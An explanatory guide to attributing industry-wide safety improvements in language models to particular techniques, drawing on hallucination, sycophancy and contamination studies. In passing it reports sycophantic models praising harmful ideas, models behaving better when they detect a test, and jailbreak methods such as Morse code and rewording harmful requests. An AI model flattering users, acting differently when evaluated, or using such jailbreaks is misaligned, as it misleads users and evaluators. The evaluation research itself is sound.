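# How to tell which techniques caused an industry-wide improvement in model safety

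## What it means to say a technique caused the improvement

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. On some measures of safety, current models from many developers do better than the models of two or three years ago. The usual example is hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that hallucinations and many other failures had "generally become less likely" since January 2025, although systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks.

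To say a technique caused the improvement is to claim that failures would be more common today without it. The fall in failures alone cannot support that claim, because developers made several changes over the same years. They trained larger models, connected them to search engines, let them use more computing time before answering, and changed what they reward in training. Some of these changes were safety techniques, meaning specific changes to training, data or deployment that a developer makes to improve safety. Others had different aims but may have improved safety anyway.

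### How developers build a model, and where safety techniques enter

Developers start by collecting and cleaning text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict that text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Safety techniques at this point change the data. For example, a developer can remove documents about dangerous biology so that the model never learns from them.

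Hallucination also begins in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true, because some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let it work them out. They show that, for such facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

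Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. In the best-known version, the rewards come from human ratings. Many safety techniques belong to this stage, including training on known attacks and rewarding abstention (declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know"). Kalai and colleagues credit several post-training methods with reducing hallucination, and explain that it persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, compared with zero for "I don't know", so tuning a model to score well on these tests trains it to guess.

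Finally, developers build the model into a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers add more safety techniques at this stage, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. After release, they monitor use and update the product. The user experiences the combined result of every stage.

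### Hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaks

Kalai and colleagues give an example of hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. They also count a summary that changes the name of the user's friend from Hill to Lucas, a reply that contradicts itself, and any claim that nobody can verify. Two published hallucination rates may therefore cover different things, which is a measurement problem.

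Sycophancy is giving a less accurate answer to agree with or flatter the user. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku whose last line has six syllables instead of five, and the model offers only praise.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Methods include putting the request in Morse code and translating it into a language that is rare in the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, many leading models now resist most published methods, but people keep finding new ones.

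A technique can reduce one of these failures without reducing the others. Training on human ratings teaches a model useful behavior, but Bengio and colleagues note that too much optimization for human approval can produce sycophancy. Anyone who claims that a technique improved "safety" therefore has to say which failure they mean.

### Three claims about one technique

Suppose a developer's model gives false answers to 50% of a set of factual questions. The developer then releases a successor that is larger, can search the web, and has had abstention training, which rewards saying "I don't know" over guessing wrong. The successor gives false answers to 20% of the same questions, and the developer credits the abstention training.

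That could mean three things, and people often run them together:

- The experimental claim: abstention training can reduce false answers in an experiment.
- The release claim: abstention training reduced false answers in this particular successor.
- The industry claim: abstention training explains a stated share of the decline across all developers' models.

Courts already distinguish whether something can cause a harm from whether it did so in a particular case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women alleged that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. The court found it unproven that Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, and left the question open for 80.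 It also found that the plaintiffs could not establish that the drug had caused diabetes in the two women whose cases it examined most closely. Safety techniques also have something like a dose. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

Asking how much a technique improved safety across the industry is like asking how much of a national fall in deaths one drug produced, and the lawsuit has no equivalent question. Estimating the drug's effect on national deaths requires knowing how many people took it. Estimating a technique's effect on the industry likewise requires knowing how widely developers used it.

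### What the experimental claim needs

The experimental claim needs an ablation, an experiment that trains or runs a system with and without one component and keeps the rest the same. The invented developer would train its successor twice, with identical size, data and search tool, and omit abstention training from one of the runs. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a training change in just this way. Written for an error rate, their definition is:

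effect = E[error rate, recipe with the change] − E[error rate, same recipe without it]

The E stands for expected value, the average over many repetitions. The definition uses an average because training involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models. If we compare only one run with the technique to one without it, the difference can be due to chance. The definition also applies to a single recipe, and the same technique may have a larger or smaller effect in another.

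Such experiments exist for abstention training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of answers to one question, and training makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward schemes. Under the two-level scheme, an abstention and a hallucination both earn −1, so training doesn't favor one over the other. Under the three-level scheme, an abstention earns 0 and a hallucination −1, so when a group contains both, training shifts the model toward abstaining. In these runs, the two-level reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while the three-level reward preserved a meaningful amount. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, moderate rewards for abstention significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe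 loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The same kind of reward can also go wrong. *KARL* (2026) examines early training, when the group of replies to a hard question often contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions then always earn more than the group's average reward, so the model abstains more and more. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and learning stops. This is a good reason to read "abstention training works" as "abstention training worked in these recipes".

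### What the release claim needs

The release claim depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the developer had not used the technique. In the example, the right comparison is with a model that has the successor's size and search tool but no abstention training. Comparing the successor with the old model would credit abstention training with the whole drop from 50% to 20%, even though the old model is also smaller and has no search. Suppose the successor without abstention training would have given false answers to 40% of questions. Then abstention training lowered the rate by 20 points, and the extra size and the search tool account for the other 10.

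Nobody outside the company can observe that 40%, and the company may not know it either. König and colleagues point out that developers make design decisions for models so large that they can train them only once. Developers therefore test smaller models or cheaper versions of the change, and assume the result carries over. Sometimes it does, as when one team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. In other cases, changing other training settings changed the conclusion, and developers cannot tell from experiments on small models alone which case applies.

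Release documents tend not to identify which technique caused an improvement. For example, in the *GPT-5* system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI says it has made "significant advances in reducing hallucinations", but that sentence doesn't name a technique.

A **confounder** affects both the use of a technique and the safety result, so the two move together. Dawid and Musio use the example of a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two are equally good. With models, the bias often makes the technique look better than it is. If a developer uses its newest training methods, such as abstention training, only on its largest models, the size of those models also lowers their error rates, independently of the training.

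Comparing many developers does not remove confounding. König and colleagues single out calendar time as a prominent confounder. Newer models need much less computation to reach a given test score, but developers improved their designs over the same years that they shifted their training data toward the kinds of tasks that appear in tests, so either change could explain the gain. Investigators can adjust only for confounders they observe, and many developers keep even the size of their models secret.

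A **mediator** is something a technique changes that in turn changes the safety result. In the running example, the mediator is the abstention rate. Training raises it, and false answers fall because the model declines questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives figures for two real models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

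| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

Wrong answers fell by 49 points while correct answers hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement coincided with more abstention. The newer model was also selective about which questions it answered, getting about 46% of them right, compared with about 24% for o4-mini. But this is a comparison of two different models, not an ablation, so it shows that errors fell through abstention but not what made the newer model abstain more.

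An investigator should hold confounders such as model size constant and let mediators such as abstention rate vary. Comparing only models with equal abstention rates would remove the effect of abstention training.

Mediators can also move backward from one release to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, giving more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

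*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best data on what a cause does in general leave a range of possible answers about a single case. In the invented example, the successor gives 20 false answers to 100 questions with abstention training and would give 40 without it. The training might have prevented 20 false answers and introduced none, or prevented 40 and introduced 20. So if someone picks one of the 80 questions without a false answer, the chance that the training is the reason is between 25% and 50%. A developer that has saved both versions of the model can narrow this range by putting the same question to each of them many times, whereas a doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient.

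### What the industry claim needs

A technique that works very well and that few people encounter explains little of an industry-wide change. The industry claim therefore needs adoption as well as effect. In the simplest case:

contribution to the industry's decline = effect in the models that use the technique × share of queries those models handle

Suppose that abstention training cuts the error rate from 40% to 20% wherever developers use it, and that the models with it handle 30% of all queries. It then lowers the industry's average error rate by 20 × 0.30 = 6 points. If that average fell by 25 points over the period, abstention training accounts for 24% of the decline, and other causes account for the remaining 19 points. Someone who looked only at an experiment in which errors halved could have credited the technique with most of the decline.

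Each input is open to dispute. The effect must hold in the models that people use, and König and colleagues warn that effects can vary substantially between model families, so an average across several families may not be accurate for any of them. Adoption must be measured by share of queries rather than number of developers, since one popular product can handle more queries than dozens of small ones. Only new adoption counts. If models handling 10% of queries already used the technique when the period began, adoption increased by only 20 percentage points, and the contribution drops to 4 points. When two techniques prevent the same errors, their separate contributions will not add up to the total, a problem that methods such as Shapley shares address.

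An industry average can also fall without any model changing, because users move to better models. In the earlier example, the developer's old model errs on 50% of questions and its successor errs on 20%. When the old model handles 80% of the developer's queries and the successor handles the rest, the average error rate is 44%. Once the successor handles 80%, the average falls 18 points to 26%.

Such moves can happen very quickly, since a new default model reaches even people who never chose a model. On August 6, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new default for everyday chats on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, as part of an update that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant.

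Techniques deserve some credit for a shift of this kind. In the example, 60% of queries moved to a model on which abstention training had lowered errors by 20 points, which accounts for 12 of the 18 points of improvement. Size and search account for the other 6. The 12 points required both the training and the move, so an investigator who counts them once as "better training" and again as "users switching" will explain more improvement than took place. An average that gives each model equal weight doesn't depend on how many people use each one, but it changes whenever developers add or withdraw models, and it doesn't describe what users experience.

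### The order of checks

An investigator should take the checks in this order:

1. Write down the claim: which technique, which failure, which models, which period, and whether the average counts models or queries.
2. Check that the failure rate really fell, with the same definition and the same test at both ends.
3. Find out whether leaked test questions, or training aimed at the test, produced part of the fall.
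4. Separate the technique from the changes that came with it, such as greater size, search, longer reasoning and product filters.
5. Look for an ablation, and compare developers and releases only where none exists.
6. Multiply the effect by adoption, and divide the credit among the causes that remain.
7. List the facts that only developers hold and that could change the answer.

The early checks establish the size of the real decline, which the later checks then divide among techniques. If 10 of the 25 points in the hypothetical decline come from a change in the test, the real decline is 15 points. If abstention training still accounts for 6 points, its share rises from 24% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about it. If the second check shows that there was no real decline, there is no improvement to attribute, and the expensive work on ablations and adoption can wait.

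## Checking that the improvement is real

Most of the hallucination rates that developers and testing companies publish are not comparable with each other. To show that hallucination fell, an investigator needs results for an older and a newer model on the same questions, scored the same way. Few published trends meet that standard. The ones that come closest show large improvements on some kinds of failure, little change on others, and worse results on a few.

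### Why rates from different tests don't form one curve

The search company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarize documents, and an error is a statement that the document doesn't support. SimpleQA and a newer test, AA-Omniscience, provide no documents, so the model has to recall each fact from its training. In a third kind of test, such as HalluHard, the model holds a long conversation and cites sources for its claims. An error there can be citing a source that doesn't exist or a real source that doesn't support the claim.

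A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, it might make errors in 2% of its summaries but answer 40% of recall questions incorrectly. A chart that used a recall test for 2024 and a summary test for 2026 would then show hallucination falling by 95%, even if the model had not changed.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, treats Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience as separate measures. It also reports a lack of standardized data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability. Nobody can yet show an industry-wide improvement in those areas, so it is too early to ask which techniques caused one.

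A single test can also change. Vectara moved its leaderboard to a larger set of longer documents in November 2025, so rates from before and after the change are effectively results from two different tests.

### One pair of results, several hallucination rates

Even when the test stays the same, the size of the improvement depends on how the metric is defined. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) give three different hallucination rates and a net score of right answers minus wrong ones.

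| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions the model did not get right | 99% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions the model tried to answer | 76% | 54% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers, in points | −51 | −4 |

OpenAI uses the first definition. AA-Omniscience uses the second, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In those cases, o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The third is the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, and it improved the least.

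If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered only 48% of them, the same share as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. Answering less often would therefore account for about 39 points of the 49-point fall in wrong answers. The other 10 points came from better selection of which questions to answer or from greater factual knowledge. The published figures can't separate these two causes, but making both models answer every question would.

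If the newer model had improved mainly by knowing more, its accuracy should have risen. The result fits better with the model guessing less readily, which is the aim of abstention training. But an instruction in the prompt could have the same effect, as could longer reasoning that exposes a doubtful answer before the model gives it.

Kalai and colleagues use the comparison to argue against scoring models on accuracy alone. On accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, so an accuracy leaderboard would record the newer model as a small step backward. Their remedy is to penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, as some exams for students do. The effect of a penalty is easy to work out. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *p* points, then a model that has probability *c* of being right expects this from answering:

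expected score = c − p(1 − c)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *c*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than p/(1 + p), where p is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% likely.

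Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few hallucination tests will have little effect as long as hundreds of established tests still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of the main tests changed. If they are right, a change in how popular leaderboards score answers could reduce hallucination in many developers' models at once. An investigator who looked only at training methods might then credit whichever technique developers used in response, and overlook the scoring change that led them all to adopt it.

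### The rise in 2025

The choice of o4-mini as the older model also matters, because it came out when hallucination had got worse on some tests. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The earlier reasoning model, o1, hallucinated on 16% of questions, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

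Accuracy was 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. So o3 gave more right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones, and OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall. The figures support this, since 37% of questions ended in neither a right answer nor a hallucination for o1, compared with 8% for o3. Compared with o1, o3 made more errors while declining less, roughly the reverse of gpt-5-thinking-mini's result on SimpleQA.

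o4-mini was also less accurate than o1, so answering more often does not fully explain its rise. OpenAI pointed out that smaller models know less about the world.

A trend that starts with o4-mini therefore starts near a peak. Some of the later fall in hallucination may have only reversed a recent increase, and a before-and-after comparison would give too much credit to a technique that only returned hallucination to its earlier level. Including several models from before the period of interest would correct for this. However, o1's 16% on PersonQA can't be plotted on the same line as gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26% on SimpleQA, because the two benchmarks contain different questions.

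### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience provides a longer record of how well models recall facts without search. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, launched it in November 2025 with questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with a score of 13, and that only four of 40 models scored above zero.

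By the start of November 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. In October, the company had removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. That lowered most models' scores, but the company says the drop does not mean the models got worse. The best score rose from 13 to 54 despite the harder questions, so the rise probably understates how much the best models improved.

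Most of the improvement seems to have come from not answering, as on SimpleQA. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56% in March 2026. Combined with its earlier net score of 13, that implies wrong answers on a little over 40% of questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ and the two figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from listings four months apart, but the fall in wrong answers is far larger than the change in accuracy.

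Other leading models reached high scores in a different way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same version of the test, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. It got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but on the rest it gave wrong answers much more often instead of declining to answer. An investigator asking which technique reduced hallucination in "the best models" could therefore get a different answer depending on which of these two they meant.

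The company's lowest hallucination rates over 2026 show how misleading a series of records can be.

| Listing | Lowest hallucination rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0% | Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus |
| April 2026 | 17% | Grok 4.20 |
| June 2026 | 1% | MiniCPM5-1B |
| November 2026 (new questions) | 4% | Gemini 4 Argon |

The 0% rate in March is almost certainly a data error. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8 at the end of 2025, so a 0% rate would mean it knew the answer to only about one question in 20. A month later, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis showed for any model was 17%.

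The 1% that Artificial Analysis listed in June for MiniCPM5-1B has a different explanation. The model, whose name suggests about a billion parameters, hardly ever gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. A model can achieve this by declining nearly every question, however little it knows. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about answering a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, but one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be.

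An industry trend should therefore average the results of models chosen by a fixed rule, such as each major developer's default model every quarter. It should also show accuracy and abstention beside the hallucination rate. If a test has changed, the investigator can run some models on both versions to estimate how much of the difference in scores is due to the change in questions. Artificial Analysis publishes such a comparison for the two versions of its test. It also reports that scores on public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, which makes contamination less of a worry here.

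### Fifty findings, tested again

A leaderboard tracks one kind of failure. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study, tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for newer models. It used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They included large and small models, some downloadable and others that only their developers can run.

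For each finding, they gave every model the same task and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then divided the trend's value for September 2026 by the size reported in the original paper. A result of 1 means the behavior is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
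|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

One of the expired findings comes from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, although some of the other models they tested still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post that shares the title of Queen and Zou's study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the most advanced models now invent citations at a rate at or near zero.

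This is better evidence of improvement than most, because the task stayed the same and the results cover several developers. Even in this study, though, hallucination has not been solved. Other kinds, such as false statements about specialized subjects and references to software packages that don't exist, have become less common but persist. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, also still work, though less often.

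A finding can also meet the threshold while many failures remain. If the effect is the share of fake citations, for example, a finding that started at 55% counts as expired once the trend reaches 11%. And because the trend is measured across models, a finding can expire while the behavior remains strong in some of them.

Researchers tend to write papers about failures that stand out in the models of the time, and to cite the most striking results. Later models would therefore probably show weaker effects on average even if models in general were not improving, just as unusually tall parents tend to have children somewhat shorter than themselves. This can't explain a fall from 55% to almost nothing, but it could explain part of the weakening elsewhere.

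Many of the expired findings also have little to do with safety, such as failures to count letters, do arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases or find facts in the middle of long documents. The 44% figure therefore does not measure the share of safety problems that developers have fixed.

Behaviors also lasted very different lengths of time. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that those that faded lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the paper that described it, while a stereotype about Black women being resilient lasted more than three years. Such a wide range would be surprising if one technique or one general trend had caused all the improvement.

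### Sycophancy went both ways

Three findings grew stronger. In the one on sycophancy, models' praise now follows the user's stated preference more closely than it did in the original paper. The other two are that models acting as judges favor their own work, and that models asked for random numbers pick some far more often than others.

The study found an increase in only one form of flattery, although headlines reported that flattery was increasing. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held. For example, models had largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when the user challenged it. A technique that teaches a model to hold its position on a factual question may not stop it from praising a poem because the user likes it.

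*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a different measure and found no trend. Its researchers asked 102 models from 17 companies about decisions that people were considering, and had another model count the points for and against each person's initial leaning. Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. Newer models were no more one-sided than older ones, and there was no significant trend in flattery or agreement either.

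These results are compatible, because deferring to a challenge, praising what the user likes and giving one-sided advice are different forms of sycophancy. But the results rule out a simple claim that sycophancy has declined across the industry. Anyone who wants to credit a technique has to start with the particular form that declined.

### Falling rates and rising totals

Fake citations have become rare in tests of the newest models but more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. The problem was worst in fields that adopted AI quickly, and among small teams and early-career authors.

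Both findings can be true. The number of fake citations depends on how often models invent them, how many citations people ask for, and how many fakes get past authors and reviewers. If the rate per citation falls to a fifth while use grows tenfold, the total doubles. The findings also cover different periods. People who published papers in 2025 were using models from 2025 or earlier, many of them at least a year older than GPT-6.1-Sol.

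An investigator should use the rate to judge whether a technique made models more reliable, and the total to judge whether fake citations are doing less damage to science. The evidence on the total points to a worsening problem, at least through 2025.

### Models that change under one name

All of these comparisons assume that a model's name always refers to the same system. But most researchers use commercial models over the internet, where a model identifier "addresses a service, not an artefact" (Joshi, 2026, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*). The company running the service can change the system without changing the name.

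Users sometimes notice when a model changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the chatbot praised any idea they had, including harmful ones. Губайловский recounts that the company admitted relying too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes in training. A sycophancy test run that week would have given very different results from one run a month earlier, though the model's name was the same.

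Other changes are harder to spot. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the results of asking Claude Sonnet 5 every day when its training data ended. The model usually answered January 2026. On six days in September it answered August 2026 instead, and on those days its comments were about 16% longer and its scores for the political reforms it was rating were lower. The paper concludes that the company had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. Someone using the chat interface could have noticed this only by asking the model. A model's statements about itself are not reliable, but here they changed together with its other behavior.

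An unannounced model update can have a large effect on a safety result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions. It tested the same endpoint (the address through which a program calls a model) twice, two months apart, and the behavior reversed completely. If a developer had announced a new safety technique between those dates, people might have credited the technique with a change that came from an unannounced update.

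A model's score can change without its ability changing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported large changes in ChatGPT's behavior over a few months, and many readers concluded that it was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that its capabilities had declined. The model now responded differently to certain prompts, but slightly different wording brought out the same ability.

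Joshi's own experiment shows how a change in the testing setup can produce an apparent improvement. The models played a form of chess in which each side secretly chooses the piece whose capture ends the game, and they estimated which enemy piece it was. In an earlier study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimates had been worse than giving every piece the same probability. Joshi reran the old setup on new games, and the model's error score was again higher than that of equal probabilities, by 0.053. Joshi then compared the old setup with a rebuilt one that differed in six ways, using the same model name on a single day. The model's error relative to equal probabilities was 0.043 lower in the rebuilt setup. A Gemini 3.7 model tested in the rebuilt setup did better than equal probabilities by about 0.01.

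Much of the clear improvement from the old model in the old setup to the new model in the new one came from the setup, but anyone who compared only those two combinations would have credited it to the model. The safest comparison is to run both models in the same setup over the same few days. Repeating the test some weeks later gives an idea of how much the services themselves vary.

### Models that nobody can test again

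That comparison is possible only while the older model is still available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) surveyed biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026, covering the 50 models they used most. In 42% of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Commercial models with secret weights made up 78% of the cases, and outsiders have no copy of such a model to use once the company withdraws it.

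Models can be retired much sooner. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly gave eight models the same prompts to see how consistently they identified the rules in those prompts. Within ten weeks, four of the eight were no longer available from the service Sarkar had used. A ninth model had returned no results, possibly because the test stopped waiting too soon, but by then it was too late to find out. These were open models, so in principle someone could run them on other hardware, although the largest had 675 billion parameters.

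Sarkar's results also show that a small test can be unreliable for ranking models with similar scores. When Sarkar redrew the sample of prompts many times, the last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. If an investigator cannot repeat a small test because a model has been retired, they may never learn whether a narrow difference between that model and its successor was real.

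Delays in publishing make all this worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median age of the models rose from 246 days for publications in 2023 to 531 days for those in 2026. By 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Turner cites a paper from April 2026 that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain exam questions but had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

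A chart of hallucination rates should plot each model at its release date. If it uses the publication date of the results instead, a failure that had already become rare can appear to persist for another year or two, and a technique introduced after the decline may seem to have preceded it.

Sarkar recommends that researchers publish the raw output of every run, along with the date of the test. Later researchers can then apply a new definition to an old model's answers, for instance by separating abstentions from wrong answers where the first study counted both as failures. Asking a withdrawn model new questions requires a saved copy of the model.

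## Ruling out leaked questions and training to the test

A model can improve on an unchanged test without improving anywhere else. The test's questions may have entered the model's training data. The developer may have trained the model on material that resembles the test, or may publish only favorable results. The model may also detect that someone is testing it and behave better than it otherwise would.

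Factual tests such as SimpleQA are most vulnerable to leaked and imitated questions, because each question has a fixed answer that a model can memorize. Tests of behavior, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, have no fixed answers, but a model can learn what the test prompts look like. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reworded two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, to remove words with obviously sinister associations while keeping the intent. Across 10 models, earlier conclusions about safety no longer held. A model's ability to recognize a test also seems to matter more for tests of behavior. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Selective publication can distort the results of both factual and behavioral tests.

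### Leaked questions and imitations

Popular tests are on the web, where developers collect training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a public training dataset for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have given to almost every new model, and found matches for 27.7% of the exam's entries. Leaks can also happen in post-training. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so outsiders can check it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, even though the developers had tried to filter out test questions. The developers have since fixed the error.

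Leaked questions can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every question in six tests. That model averaged 53% on those tests, compared with 42% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples.

Spiesberger and colleagues mainly studied imitations, meaning training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They wrote four variants of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and put these 500 variants into a set of 10,000 training examples. This made imitations of a given question about as common as they estimate them to be naturally in Olmo 3's data. On 125 other MuSR questions, three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher than copies trained without the variants.

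Olmo 3 did not improve on a different test built from detective stories, but this is weak evidence because it started barely above guessing. In a programming experiment, the gains did carry over to a second test, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Training on imitations therefore sometimes teaches a real skill, though sometimes it only raises scores on the test being imitated.

For hallucination, training to the test could mean training a model on thousands of short trivia questions and rewarding it for declining the hard ones. The model might learn to say "I don't know" to trivia but still invent details in a long report. Developers can also train to the test unintentionally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many people try to improve scores on the same popular test, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that test.

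Leaked answers cannot explain the difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, because the newer model got no more questions right. Training on similar questions could explain it, by teaching the newer model when to decline to answer.

### When a model is supposed to know the answer

A model trained on the solution to a reasoning problem can give the answer without reasoning. Factual recall is different, because a model can only recall someone's birthday if the date was in its training data. It is legitimate for the date to come from an encyclopedia but not from a published copy of the test, because the test's questions are a sample of the facts users might ask about, and memorizing the sample doesn't help with the rest.

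Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest separating leaked questions from relevant knowledge by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the model's exposure to the material. It would have prevented the model from reading a copy of the test, but not from reading an encyclopedia. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a similar rule. It searches the web for each question and its answer, and flags the question if a page contains it almost word for word, but not if the page contains only the relevant knowledge.

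A developer might notice that its model does badly on the topics in a test and add documents about those topics to its training data. This is a gray area because no question has leaked and the model does know more, but its score now overstates how much it knows about other topics. Angulo and colleagues call exposure to a test's source documents derivative contamination, and keeping the test private doesn't prevent it.

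A model that has memorized a test question often fails when the question is changed slightly. *Hubble* (2025) deliberately put test questions into the training data of its own models. Some came from WinoGrande, in which every question has a twin with a small change that reverses the answer. The models' gains on the inserted questions did not carry over to the twins. Evaluators can check for memorization of a factual test in a similar way by asking for the same fact in reverse, for example by giving a date and asking who was born on it. But a wrong answer is only a hint of memorization, because even facts a model learned legitimately can be harder for it to recall in one direction than the other.

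### Searching, rewording and comparing dates

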